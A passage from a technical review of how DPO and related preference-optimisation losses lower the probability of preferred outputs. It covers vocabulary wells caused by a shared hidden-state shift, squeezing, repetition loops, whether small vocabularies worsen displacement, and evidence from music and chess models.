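The clearest evidence for dispersion comes from a toy model, a three-layer network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses are preferred, four are rejected, and two never appear in the training pairs. The eight responses in the training pairs each started with a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the preferred responses became more likely at first and then less likely, and probability moved to the two unseen responses.

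Each response is a single choice made in the same context as its rival, so if the logits were free parameters, training would leave the logits of unseen responses unchanged. The dispersion must therefore come from weights that the network shares across prompts and responses, as in the Persona runs. Yan and colleagues also varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 to imitate outputs sampled from the model itself and 0.02 to imitate outputs from elsewhere. Dispersion was mildest when both outputs started out likely, and in that case the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6.

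They repeated the comparison with Baichuan2, a family of Chinese and English language models, on mathematics problems. The preferred outputs were either solutions from the dataset or answers sampled from Baichuan2-33B. The rejected outputs came from Baichuan2-33B or from a weaker Qwen model. The table gives the results for the 13B model, which trained on the same pairs. Before DPO, GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the 13B model's answers, averaged over two test sets.

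| Preferred output from | Rejected output from | Change in preferred log-probability per token | Change in rejected log-probability per token | Full marks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8% |

The preferred outputs lost probability only in the setting with the best scores, and the same was true of the 33B model. Yan and colleagues attribute the good result to the rejected outputs losing probability slowly in that setting. But in the 13B model, the setting where the rejected outputs lost probability fastest had the second-best score, so speed alone does not explain the ranking. The measurements also cover only the two outputs in each pair, so they do not show whether unseen outputs gained probability.

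### A shift shared by every hidden state

Squeezing favours likely tokens, so it cannot easily explain a model that repeats a token it almost never used before. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found many such models and traced the failure to their hidden states.

Most of their experiments use a per-token ranking loss. Like SimPO, it averages each output's log-probability over its tokens and uses no reference model. It omits SimPO's fixed margin and can rank lists of outputs as well as pairs. The main dataset has 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be.

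Llama-2-7B learned the ranking almost perfectly, scoring the best response highest on 99.5% of 600 new lists. Yet almost every text it generated broke down into repetitions of "textt", a token that had been extremely unlikely before training. At each position of the rejected outputs, Li and colleagues measured how much probability tokens had lost since the start of training. They found that 89% of the total had gone to "textt". They call such a token a vocabulary well.

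They repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the standard amount of training. Twelve formed a single-token well, and the other two cycled through forms of one word. The table shows some of the results.

| Base model | Amount of training | Released probability on top token | Degenerate samples | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
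| Llama-2-7B | 1× | 89% | 96% | "textt" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | 88% | 18% | ".scalablytyped" |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6× | 90% | 21% | "contador" |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3× | 27% | 80% | Forms of "collision" |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6×, no collapse | 44% | 11% | Ordinary tokens |

The other two models that did not collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, trained for at most three times the standard amount. Even so, "speed" dominated 39% of Phi-3-mini's samples.

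A count of repeated phrases can miss some wells, because some appear only after the visible answer has ended and others keep changing form. This helps explain how a single token could take most of the released probability in Llama-3.1-8B while only 18% of samples counted as degenerate.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues compared the final hidden states of each trained model with those of its base model. The change at position $t$ splits into two parts,

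$$h_t-h_t^{\text{base}}=\bar b+r_t,$$

where $\bar b$ is the average change over positions and outputs and $r_t$ is what remains at that position. The average was large. It pointed in nearly the same direction for different prompts and for preferred and rejected outputs. Li and colleagues call it the common-mode offset. Since the logit of token $v$ is $w_v\cdot h_t$, the shared shift adds $w_v\cdot\bar b$ to that logit at every position, whatever the text says. Tokens with long unembedding vectors that point along the shift gain most.

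This shift barely changes the ranking loss because it lowers the scores of both outputs by nearly the same amount. When the researchers added the shift from the Llama-2 run to the base model, the average log-probability per token fell by 65.1 for preferred responses and 65.2 for rejected ones. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 but changed the margin on an average list by only 0.2 to 2.7.

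### Four tests of the cause

The shift could be a by-product of collapse, so Li and colleagues manipulated it directly. They first added each part of the change separately to the base model's hidden states. The shared shift alone made the well token the most likely at nearly every position of the rejected outputs, more often than the complete change did. The position-specific part rarely did so and partly counteracted the well.

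Next, they trained with centring, which subtracts the shared shift from the hidden states when computing the loss on rejected outputs. With centring, pointing the shift towards one token no longer reduces the loss. In the Llama-2 driving run, most of the shift remained, but it no longer favoured any one token and a well did not form.

They also added the trained shift to an untouched base model. The token "well" then dominated the output for every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length never produced "well". When they removed the part of the shift that pointed at the "well" token, the model collapsed onto another token.

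Finally, they corrected the collapsed Llama-2 model's logits during generation. Subtracting half of the logit changes that the shift caused reduced degenerate answers on 60 held-out prompts from 100% to none, and the average log-probability per token of the preferred responses rose from −13.4 to −4.7. Correcting only the well token's logit left 22% of answers degenerate. The repaired model wrote normally but did not produce the required answer format, which it had never learned.

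Together these tests are strong evidence that the shift causes the wells in these runs. They do not show that preference training creates the shift from nothing. SFT on the preferred responses alone also produced a shared shift, about 60% as long as the one in the collapsed Llama-2 run, but it raised no logit by more than 3.4.

The model collapses only if the shift overcomes the base model's predictions. Before training, the top token's logit typically exceeded the future well token's by 17 to 39, which makes the top token at least 24 million times as likely. The well token takes over at a position when the shift raises its logit, relative to the top token's, by more than this gap. Across 510 snapshots of training runs, no well token led at more than half of positions when the median ratio of gain to gap was below 1. A median ratio above 1 did not guarantee a well. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reached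 2.75 for the token "e", which led at only 29% of positions.

### DPO grew the shift but did not collapse

The 14 collapses leave open whether DPO has the same effect, so Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with several losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. In the table, the ratio is the median gain from the shift divided by the gap, and a reward model is used to judge whether each trained model's answers are better than the base model's.

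| Loss and amount of training | Length of shift | Ratio | Degenerate samples | Wins over base model | Released probability on base model's top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, 1× | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% | 2% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model, 3× | 91 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% | 5% |
| SimPO, 1× | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% | 4% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained, 3× | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% | 5% |
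| DPO, 1× | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% | 77% |
| DPO, 3× | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% | 77% |

Standard DPO at $\beta=0.1$ produced the shared shift, which grew with more training, but it did not produce a vocabulary well. The model's answers remained better than the base model's about two-thirds of the time. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so the reference model does not explain why DPO avoided it.

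Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each loss keeps widening the margin. They calculate the margin per token at which the gradient has shrunk to about 1% of its starting weight. For a loss that averages over tokens, this margin is roughly $5/\beta$, or 42 in the collapsing run with $\beta=0.12$. DPO sums the log-probabilities of the whole output, so for an output of $n$ tokens the margin is $5/(\beta n)$, or about 0.3 with $\beta=0.1$ and the average length of 182 tokens.

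Li and colleagues' own tests suggest that this explanation is incomplete. When they ran DPO with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, which raises the figure to about 92, the ratio of gain to gap still did not pass 1. But the formula gives 5 for a ten-token output at $\beta=0.1$, so the low value for long chat answers does not apply to short outputs. They did not test DPO on outputs that short.

Output can also deteriorate without a well, as it did with SimPO. After the standard amount of training, few samples were repetitive, but many were strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored the base model's answer higher on 93% of prompts. The released probability had spread thinly over a large part of the vocabulary. Adding SimPO's shared shift to the base model did not reproduce this, so it has another cause.

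The starting model mattered too. When Li and colleagues ran SimPO with the published settings on the SimPO paper's own SFT model, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in 63% of comparisons. After three times as much training, they won only 34%.

### What a likelihood term and centring changed

One safeguard is to add an SFT-style term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response. In the Llama-2 driving run at three times the standard training, this kept degenerate samples to 2%, but 71% of the released probability still went to one rare token. Li and colleagues explain that the added term protects the desired answer but doesn't constrain the positions after it, so the released probability collects there. A developer who reads only the answers would miss this shift.

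Two other methods did worse in the same setting. With DPO-Positive, from *Smaug*, 81% of the released probability ended up in a well and 24% of samples were degenerate. With N-DPO, from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, which is designed to preserve the pair's total length-normalised probability, 78% ended up in a well and 18% of samples were degenerate.

Centring has the opposite weakness. On UltraFeedback, a model trained with centring alone won only 20% of comparisons with its base model. A model trained with the likelihood term alone won 64%, close to DPO's result.

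Li and colleagues combined centring, a likelihood term and penalties on the shift. Four base models trained this way did not form a well, even with up to three times the standard amount of training. No single token received more than 20% of the released probability, and the token that received the most was an ordinary one, such as the full stop. At most about 12% of samples were degenerate, and ranking accuracy barely changed. At six times the standard amount of training, OLMo models failed in other ways, including by ending their output too early. An extra penalty on the position-specific changes prevented these failures in OLMo-3 but not in OLMo-2.

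### Likely tokens and unlikely ones

The last column of the table of losses helps reconcile squeezing with vocabulary wells. Under DPO, 77% of the released probability went to the base model's ten most likely tokens at each position, compared with only 2% under the per-token ranking loss.

In a single downward step, a token's logit rises by at most the step size times the token's own probability, so the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million barely moves. The shared shift, by contrast, raises a token's logit at every position by an amount that depends on the token's unembedding vector, however unlikely the token is there. Rare tokens with long vectors therefore often absorb the lost probability. Ordinary tokens can absorb it too. For example, Llama-2 collapsed onto the token "Conf" when it trained on UltraFeedback.

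For ordinary DPO on long chat answers, the evidence suggests that the lost probability goes mainly to tokens that were already likely. Very unlikely tokens became dominant under losses that average over tokens, especially with a small $\beta$ or long training. Most of these comparisons used one run per setting and started from base models instead of SFT models, so in practice the change from one outcome to the other may occur at different settings.

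Ranking accuracy gives little warning of either. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to produce worse answers, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and wins over the base model. These runs used different losses, so the correlation does not show that better ranking causes worse text. The shift may be a better warning sign. In seven of the nine collapsing models that the researchers tracked closely, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight that the shift favoured most. In one case, this was visible 1,200 steps before the token took over.

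### From concentrated probability to broken text

A large fall in an answer's log-probability can be harmless if it is concentrated in a few positions. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports that a small set of outlier tokens accounts for much of the change. If two tokens in a 100-token answer each become 20,000 times less likely, the answer's log-probability drops by about 20, but the model may still handle the other 98 positions normally.

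The effect of concentration on the top token also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding selects the most likely token, so making that token even more likely doesn't change the output. Sampling produces the alternatives less often. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9, so once the top token alone passes 0.9, it is always chosen. A vocabulary well affects greedy decoding too, because it replaces the top token.

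Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, studied how repetition begins and persists. Their work concerns Llama models before and after pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, and does not involve DPO. For text to count as repetitive, generation has to enter a loop and then stay in it. If $a$ is the probability of the available tokens that continue the loop and $e$ that of the tokens that leave it, the chance of staying for another step is

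$$\rho=\frac{a}{a+e}.$$

If the model stays in a repetition with constant probability $\rho$ at each step, it stays for $k$ steps with probability $\rho^k$. Over 20 steps, this is 12% for $\rho = 0.90$ and 82% for $\rho = 0.99$, so a small loss of probability on the alternatives can turn a brief repetition into a long one.

The worked example of squeezing shows how preference training could have this effect. If A is the only token that continues a loop, the downward step against D raises $\rho$ from 0.70 to 0.81 under plain sampling. The chance of 20 repetitions in a row rises about 18-fold, but only to 1.5%. Long loops would become common after many such steps, or if the model was already nearly certain of A.

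Lee and colleagues also found that small changes at the start of a loop can prevent it. They took repetitive texts from an unpruned model, replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other likely ones and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. Whether DPO causes loops may therefore depend more on its effect at a few critical positions than on the average log-probability of an output.

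Output can also break in ways other than repetition. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages over tokens and adds a likelihood term. The probability of the preferred outputs barely changed during training, and over 96% of the margin came from pushing the rejected ones down.

One test required the model to sort questions into five categories by writing the exact label. The preference data contained no examples of this task. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, averaged over eight runs. Partway through training, 19.6% of answers were not valid labels. The model typically made up labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". The share of invalid answers later fell to 10.6%, but the share with a valid but wrong label rose to 25.8%.

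In the same runs, accuracy at extracting three fields from a filing fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Some tasks therefore got worse even though the probability of the preferred outputs stayed stable and most of the model's abilities in this narrow field seemed intact. Yuan did not train a comparison model without the likelihood term, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the errors came from the push against rejected outputs or from another part of the training.

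## Does a small vocabulary make displacement worse?

Displacement doesn't require a small vocabulary. Pythia-410M, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, also showed it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred outputs by 11.9 and that of unrelated outputs by 27.6, while the log-probability of the model's top choices rose by 5.9. The other language models that showed displacement also have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more.

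A small vocabulary could still make displacement worse, but none of these studies trained models with different vocabulary sizes on the same task. The argument for an effect therefore relies on arithmetic about small vocabularies and measurements from text models.

### Four properties under one name

A "small vocabulary" can mean any of four properties: few symbols, low entropy, heavy overlap between the outputs in a pair, or few acceptable outputs. These often occur together, but none implies the others.

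Entropy measures how uncertain the next symbol is. Four equally likely symbols give 2 bits, and 50,000 equally likely tokens give 15.6 bits. A small alphabet limits the entropy of each symbol but still allows many possible outputs. For example, there are about 10^60 DNA sequences of 100 letters. A model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can also have very low entropy if it's nearly certain of the next token. The table roughly compares five kinds of output on the four properties.

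| Output | Symbols | Entropy per symbol | Overlap within a pair | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers from a general model | Tens of thousands, few in use | Low | None if each answer is one token | Spellings of one answer |
| DNA | 4 | At most 2 bits, often close to it | High | Depends on the task |
| Proteins | 20 | At most 4.3 bits | Low by chance, very high between variants of one protein | Often many |
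| Molecule strings, written character by character | About 50 | At most 5.6 bits, near zero where a bracket must close | Moderate to high | Many in open-ended design, few for a given compound |
| Mathematical answers | Tens of thousands | Low near the final result | High if only a digit differs | One result, reached in many ways |

Razin and colleagues link DPO's lower mathematics scores to the small number of correct answers. Those scores came from models with large vocabularies, so they are evidence about the effect of having few acceptable outputs, not of having a small vocabulary.

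The argument that a small vocabulary makes displacement worse has four premises:

1. Rejected outputs reuse the symbols and local contexts of good outputs.
2. Pushing the rejected outputs down therefore pushes good outputs down too.
3. The probability this releases concentrates on a few outputs.
4. Those outputs are worse than the ones that lost probability.

### How much outputs overlap

Arithmetic supports the premise about reuse. Two random strings of $K$ equally likely symbols agree at $1/K$ of their positions on average, and there are $K^3$ possible three-symbol contexts. The table's last column gives the chance that a particular three-symbol sequence in one random 100-symbol string also occurs in another such string.

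| Alphabet | Symbols | Positions that agree | Three-symbol contexts | Chance that a context recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 4 | 1/4 | 64 | 79% |
| Proteins | 20 | 1/20 | 8,000 | 1.2% |
| Molecule strings | 50 | 1/50 | 125,000 | 0.08% |
| General text | 50,000 | 1/50,000 | 1.25 × 10^14 | Practically zero |

Two outputs can share many symbols without sharing the contexts in which those symbols occur. In random strings of 100 symbols from a 50-symbol alphabet, a symbol from one string has an 87% chance of occurring somewhere in the other, but a three-symbol context almost never appears in both. *GAW-PO* (2026) criticises an earlier method for treating a rejected token as shared whenever the preferred output contains the same token anywhere. For long DNA sequences, that rule would classify almost every letter as shared.

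Symbols in real data are not equally common, and this can matter more than how many there are. If one symbol makes up half of all text in a 50-symbol alphabet and the other 49 share the rest equally, two random strings agree at about 25% of positions, the same rate as in DNA.

General text also has a small core of common tokens. Just 69 token types, from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, make up over half of the HH-RLHF text that Saini and colleagues counted. Two strings drawn at random with those frequencies would match in at least 0.44% of positions, which is the rate for strings from an alphabet of about 230 equally common symbols.

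### Whether the pressure spreads

Upward pushes spread too, so overlap doesn't show that pushing down the rejected output harms the preferred one. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, outputs similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. If both outputs use the same symbol in contexts that the model treats as identical, the upward and downward pushes cancel. An alphabet with only 64 three-letter contexts could therefore produce both more cancellation and more interference.

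*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) deliberately uses this cancellation by training on rejected outputs that differ from the preferred ones only in a few details. The paper proves that the gradient concentrates on those details if the shared tokens contribute little enough. For example, in an output with four altered tokens and 400 shared ones, the bound on each shared token's contribution must be less than 1/200 of the corresponding figure for an altered token. The paper reports that this training reduced detail errors more than DPO with arbitrary rejected outputs did, so heavy overlap can help a model learn the intended distinction.

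However, cancellation does not protect shared tokens. Fodeh and colleagues point out that if the model gives a correct token too little probability before the two outputs first differ, DPO does not directly raise that probability.

Which effect is larger depends on how similar the model's hidden states are after the two texts, and that similarity can't be determined by counting symbols. A transformer's hidden state depends on the whole preceding sequence, so it can differ between two positions even when the last three letters match. Edit distance also failed to identify the harmful pairs in Razin and colleagues' chat data, which is another reason not to infer interference from overlap alone.

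### When the preferred output starts to fall

The bag-of-words model from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* uses the same token probabilities in every context, so lowering a token's probability in one context lowers it equally in all of them. In the earlier three-letter example, "ab" was preferred to "cb", and the probability of "ab" rose briefly before it fell.

The same calculation works for an alphabet of $K$ equally likely letters. If $t$ is the logit of "a" and $-t$ that of "c", with all other logits at zero, then

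$$\pi(\text{ab})=\frac{e^t}{(e^t+e^{-t}+K-2)^2}.$$

This probability peaks when $e^t-3e^{-t}=K-2$. The margin is $2t$.

| Letters | Margin at the peak | Probability at the peak, relative to the start | Margin at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 times | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.7 times | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 5.5 times | 11.8 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 13 times | 15.6 |
| 50,000 | 21.6 | 12,500 times | 43.3 |

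In this model, a smaller alphabet makes displacement worse because "a" takes probability from "b" sooner when there are fewer other letters to take it from. With four letters, the preferred output's probability has lost all its gain by the time the margin reaches 4.9, while with 50,000 letters it is still rising at a margin of 20.

But displacement depends on how many letters are likely at the start rather than how many the alphabet contains. If a model with 50,000 tokens starts with nearly all its probability spread evenly over four of them, the other 49,996 barely affect the sum in the denominator, and the row for four letters applies. The result is therefore better evidence for an effect of low entropy than of few symbols. It is also only a calculation, and it assumes complete sharing between contexts.

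### Whether the released probability concentrates

The squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland also depends more on the shape of the distribution than on vocabulary size. In the earlier four-token example, one step against a token with probability 0.03 raised the top token's probability from 0.70 to 0.81. If the remaining 0.27 is spread evenly over 998 tokens instead of two, the same step raises it to 0.83, so the larger vocabulary makes the concentration slightly stronger.

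Simulations do not show more squeezing in small vocabularies either. In an appendix, *Gradient-Gated DPO* repeated Ren and Sutherland's simulation with 50 and 1,000 classes. It found squeezing in both but did not measure which was worse. Ren and Sutherland had seen a clearer effect with 1,000.

Squeezing is stronger when entropy is low, that is, when a few symbols already hold most of the probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* suggests that the whole distribution becomes more peaked as squeezing affects more tokens. This is less of a risk for a DNA model whose predictions are nearly uniform than for a text model that gives one word almost all the probability.

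### Whether quality falls

Even if the first three premises hold, the damage depends on what counts as a good output. Suppose a model must write a DNA sequence of ten letters. If only one sequence is correct, 1 of the 1,048,576 possible outputs is acceptable. If the sequence only needs more Gs and Cs than As and Ts, about 38% are acceptable. Displacement is much more likely to be catastrophic in the first task, though both tasks use the same four-letter alphabet.

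These fractions show that a small alphabet can leave many acceptable outputs for probability to move to, but they do not predict how often displacement does harm, because probability does not move at random. In molecule design, for example, *Preference Optimization for Molecular Language Models* (2023) found that DPO steered models effectively towards desired properties, although it reduced the variety of molecules in some experiments.

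### Two symbols

The smallest possible vocabulary is a counterexample to the general claim. With two symbols and a one-token output, $p^-=1-p^+$, so the margin can only widen if the preferred symbol becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues' single-token theorem agrees. Its rate of change becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p^+\;\propto\;p^-\left(2\|h\|^2+\|w^+-w^-\|^2\right),$$

which is never negative. The argument from the margin is more general, since it holds for any network and any size of step.

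A yes/no question to a general model is therefore not a two-symbol task, because the model has other tokens available. In the Persona runs, "Yes" could lose probability to "yes". If a program compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and rescales them to add up to one, a wider margin always raises the preferred answer's rescaled probability. Model B from the first example gave the preferred output 0.03 and the rejected one 0.01, which would rescale to 0.75 and 0.25.

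The guarantee applies to one pair at a time. Suppose a two-symbol model initially gives the preferred symbol a probability of 0.90 after each of two prompts. If training widens the first prompt's margin by 6 and narrows the second's by 4, the average DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls from 0.693 to 0.675. The preferred symbol's probability rises to 0.9997 after the first prompt but drops to 0.14 after the second, and the average log-probability of the preferred symbols falls. This is displacement, but it is easy to notice because the model now answers the second prompt wrongly.

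The guarantee also fails once the output has two positions. In a two-letter bag-of-words model trained to prefer "ab" to "bb", all four possible outputs start at a probability of 0.25. The preferred output, "ab", loses probability from the first step. When the margin reaches 2, "ab" has fallen to 0.105 and "bb" to 0.014, while "aa" has risen to 0.776.

### Evenly spaced symbols

A small vocabulary also makes it possible to spread the unembedding vectors evenly. This helps because displacement in the single-token theorem comes from vectors that point in similar directions. The most even arrangement of $n$ vectors is a regular simplex, in which all have the same length and are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle around its centre.

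In this arrangement, the preferred and rejected vectors have a negative inner product, and every other token's vector is at right angles to $w^+-w^-$. Neither of the two terms that can cause displacement then lowers the preferred token's probability. If each vector has length $a$, the theorem reduces to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p^+\;\propto\;(1-p^++p^-)\left(\|h\|^2+\frac{n}{n-1}\,a^2\right).$$

This is the free-logit case with a different scale, and the preferred token cannot fall.

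A regular simplex of $n$ vectors needs at least $n-1$ dimensions. A vocabulary of four DNA letters therefore needs three dimensions and one of 50 symbols needs 49, which almost any network provides. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of the geometry of language models, notes that language models have too many tokens to form this arrangement.

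A model with room for a simplex may not form one. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) describes how a classifier's hidden states settle into a regular simplex when training drives the loss to zero and every class is equally common. Sequence models rarely meet these conditions. In molecule strings, for example, carbon is far more common than most other symbols, and the preceding symbols seldom determine the next one, so the loss cannot reach zero. The invented model with the tokens "No", "Never" and "Yes" had two dimensions, enough for its three vectors to form an equilateral triangle, but they were arranged differently and "No" lost probability.

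A model that starts with a perfect simplex may lose it, because DPO changes the preferred and rejected vectors at every step. The result also covers only one-token outputs, so similar hidden states can still cause displacement in longer outputs.

### Outputs that are already likely

A preferred output with a probability of 0.97 can rise only slightly but can fall a long way. Suppose 100 preferred outputs start at 0.97. If 99 rise to 1 and one drops to 0.04, their average log-probability goes down. A low-entropy task can therefore meet the definition of displacement even when nearly every preferred output has become more likely.

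The upward push is also weaker on such outputs, so interference from other contexts or pairs can overcome it more easily.

The Persona runs provide some empirical support for this, since the preferred tokens were already likely just before their probabilities fell the most. But these models had large vocabularies, so the runs are again better evidence about low entropy than about small vocabularies. This limit also affects short outputs more than long ones. If each of 100 symbols has a probability of 0.97, the whole output has a probability of only 0.05, which can still rise a lot.

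### Fewer rare tokens

A small alphabet may partly protect against vocabulary wells. In the driving experiments by Li and colleagues, most single-token wells formed on tokens that had unembedding vectors among the longest 1% in the vocabulary and never occurred in WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. An alphabet of 50 regularly used symbols has few such tokens, apart perhaps from special markers for padding or unknown characters.

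Ordinary symbols can become wells too, as "Conf" did in Llama-2, and in a small alphabet a smaller logit increase may be enough. The logit of a symbol with a probability of 0.001 is only 6.8 below that of a top symbol at 0.90, compared with typical gaps of 17 to 39 in Li and colleagues' text models. In a DNA model that gives each letter a probability of 25%, a shared shift that raises one letter's logit by 2 increases its probability to 71% at every position. Li and colleagues tested only general text models, so it is unknown which of the two effects is larger.

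### The case against large vocabularies

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes almost the opposite claim, that DPO learns inefficiently when the vocabulary is large and has a long tail of rare tokens. It proposes removing the logarithm and softmax from DPO's formula so that tokens no longer compete for a fixed amount of probability.

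The claim is about how well a DPO model judges outputs when its log-probability ratio is used as a reward, not whether preferred outputs lose probability. The paper also argues that DPO does worse than a separate reward model because good answers are harder to generate than to recognise. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) disputes that explanation and attributes the gap mainly to the DPO model's reliance on superficial token-level cues.

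Experiments outside preference training suggest that a large vocabulary and a long tail are separate matters. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) trained a small model to predict the next byte of Wikipedia text and added output tokens that were never correct. These extra competitors in the softmax did not make learning harder. The validation loss was 2.259 with 256 possible outputs, 2.253 with 1,024 and 2.264 with 4,096.

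Having too few distinct examples per token lowered accuracy in another of Murugan's tests, where a model had to learn which symbol follows which. The model reached 100% accuracy with 128 independent examples of each symbol, but only 26.6% with two examples of each symbol repeated 64 times. Rare tokens in a large vocabulary are similarly short of examples. A set of 5,000 preference pairs with 100 tokens per output contains a million tokens, an average of 250,000 for each of the four DNA letters but only 20 for each token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

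The workshop paper's claim is therefore compatible with small vocabularies making displacement more likely. Plentiful examples may help a model widen the margin quickly, and the bag-of-words calculation suggests that a model with few likely symbols can widen it less before its preferred outputs lose probability.

Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret because, as Murugan notes, changing the vocabulary usually also changes sequence length and how often each token occurs. For instance, writing DNA in groups of three letters raises the vocabulary from 4 to 64 tokens, but it also cuts the number of tokens in a sequence by two-thirds and lowers the share of positions that match by chance from 1/4 to 1/64.

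## Evidence from music, molecules, proteins, chess and other small alphabets

Researchers have applied DPO to sheet music, molecule strings, proteins, chess games and grid puzzles, all of which need far fewer symbols than general text. None of the studies below varies the vocabulary while holding everything else fixed, and most report only the quality of the trained model's output. The music and chess studies also report that the probability of preferred outputs fell.

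### Music and chess: preferred outputs lost probability

In *NotaGen*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 516-million-parameter model to compose classical music in ABC notation, which writes a score as text. The model predicts one character at a time. They pre-trained it on 1.6 million scores, then used SFT on 8,948 classical works, each labelled with its period, composer and type of ensemble.

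To make preference pairs, the researchers had the model generate about 100 pieces for each of 112 labels. They used a second model, CLaMP 2, to turn each piece into a vector and measure its similarity to the average vector of human works with the same label. They used the most similar tenth as preferred outputs and the least similar tenth as rejected outputs, then paired them at random. Both pieces in a pair used the same alphabet and conventions, but the music could be entirely different.

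Wang and colleagues found that under plain DPO, the preferred pieces lost probability and the model's output got worse. They report this in one sentence, without numbers, before switching to DPO-Positive, the loss from *Smaug* that penalises such falls in probability. They attribute the worse output to the falling probability but do not test that explanation. The result is direct evidence that displacement and degraded output can occur together in a character-level model, but it does not show how large either was.

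Over three rounds of training with DPO-Positive, the music's average similarity to the human works rose from 0.570 to 0.730, and listeners from music colleges preferred the later pieces. But perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, also rose, from 1.215 to 1.288. The typical probability of the correct character therefore dropped from 0.82 to 0.78, which lowers the log-probability of a 1,000-character passage by 58. If the researchers measured perplexity on human-written music, as is usual, the model assigned lower probability to that music even as its own compositions improved.

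They trained two other music models in the same way. MuPT also uses ABC notation but merges frequent groups of characters into single tokens. Music Event Transformer (MET) uses 3,406 tokens for the events in a MIDI file, a format that records a performance. The table compares the models before and after three rounds. A bar error is a bar whose notes do not add up to the right duration. This measure applies only to sheet music.

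| Model | Tokens | Bar errors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotaGen | Single characters | 0.27% → 0.18% | 1.215 → 1.288 |
| MuPT | Merged characters | 0.82% → 4.68% | 1.416 → 1.612 |
| MET | MIDI events | – | 1.225 → 1.229 |

Bar errors fell in the character model and rose almost sixfold in the model with merged tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that some merged tokens combine a note's pitch with its duration, so that changing their probabilities in training also disturbs durations. This would be a disadvantage of the larger vocabulary. But the two models also differ in architecture, pre-training data and learning rate, and the comparison does not cover plain DPO.

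*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) gives figures for the fall in likelihood in a 210-million-parameter chess model that plays in a style requested in words, such as "trade queens as early as possible". A vocabulary with one token for every combination of squares, piece type and promotion would need 122,880 entries. The model instead makes four separate predictions for each move: the square the piece leaves (64 options), the square it reaches (64), the type of piece (6) and any promotion (5).

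Both members of a CHSM8 preference pair contain the same moves from one human game and differ only in the description before them. In the preferred member, the description is of that game, and in the rejected member, it is of a different game. The SFT model already assigned the moves a higher probability after the correct description, so the edit-distance argument predicts a net downward push on their probability to the extent that the model treats the two contexts alike.

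Badanin trained the final model with DPO plus an SFT-style term for the moves after the right description and a KL penalty against the reference model. The table gives the average log-probability per move on held-out games, and the share of games to which the model assigns a higher probability after their own description than after another.

| Model | Right description | Wrong description | Own description more likely |
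|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.806 | −3.094 | 80.3% |
| DPO, 20 minutes | −2.846 | −3.600 | 89.3% |
| DPO, full pass through the data | −2.851 | −4.077 | 92.5% |

Even with both safeguards, the log-probability after the right description fell by 0.04 per move. One player makes about 33 moves in a game, so the probability of a typical game after the right description fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier value. After a wrong description, the game became about 20 million times less likely than before.

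The fall did little visible harm. When asked to trade queens early, the 20-minute model did so in 66.5% of games, up from 53.0% after SFT. Without a description, its Elo chess rating barely changed, from 1,792 to 1,797. But a prompt to attack the king at all costs lowered its rating by 150 points, compared with 40 after SFT. Badanin thinks the model was mainly following a reckless instruction, but acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish faithful attacking from bad play.

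The full pass used about 48 times as many games. After it, the model separated right from wrong descriptions more sharply but traded queens early in only 58.7% of games. The two runs also used different batch sizes, and Badanin could not establish why better discrimination on the pairs did not lead to better play.

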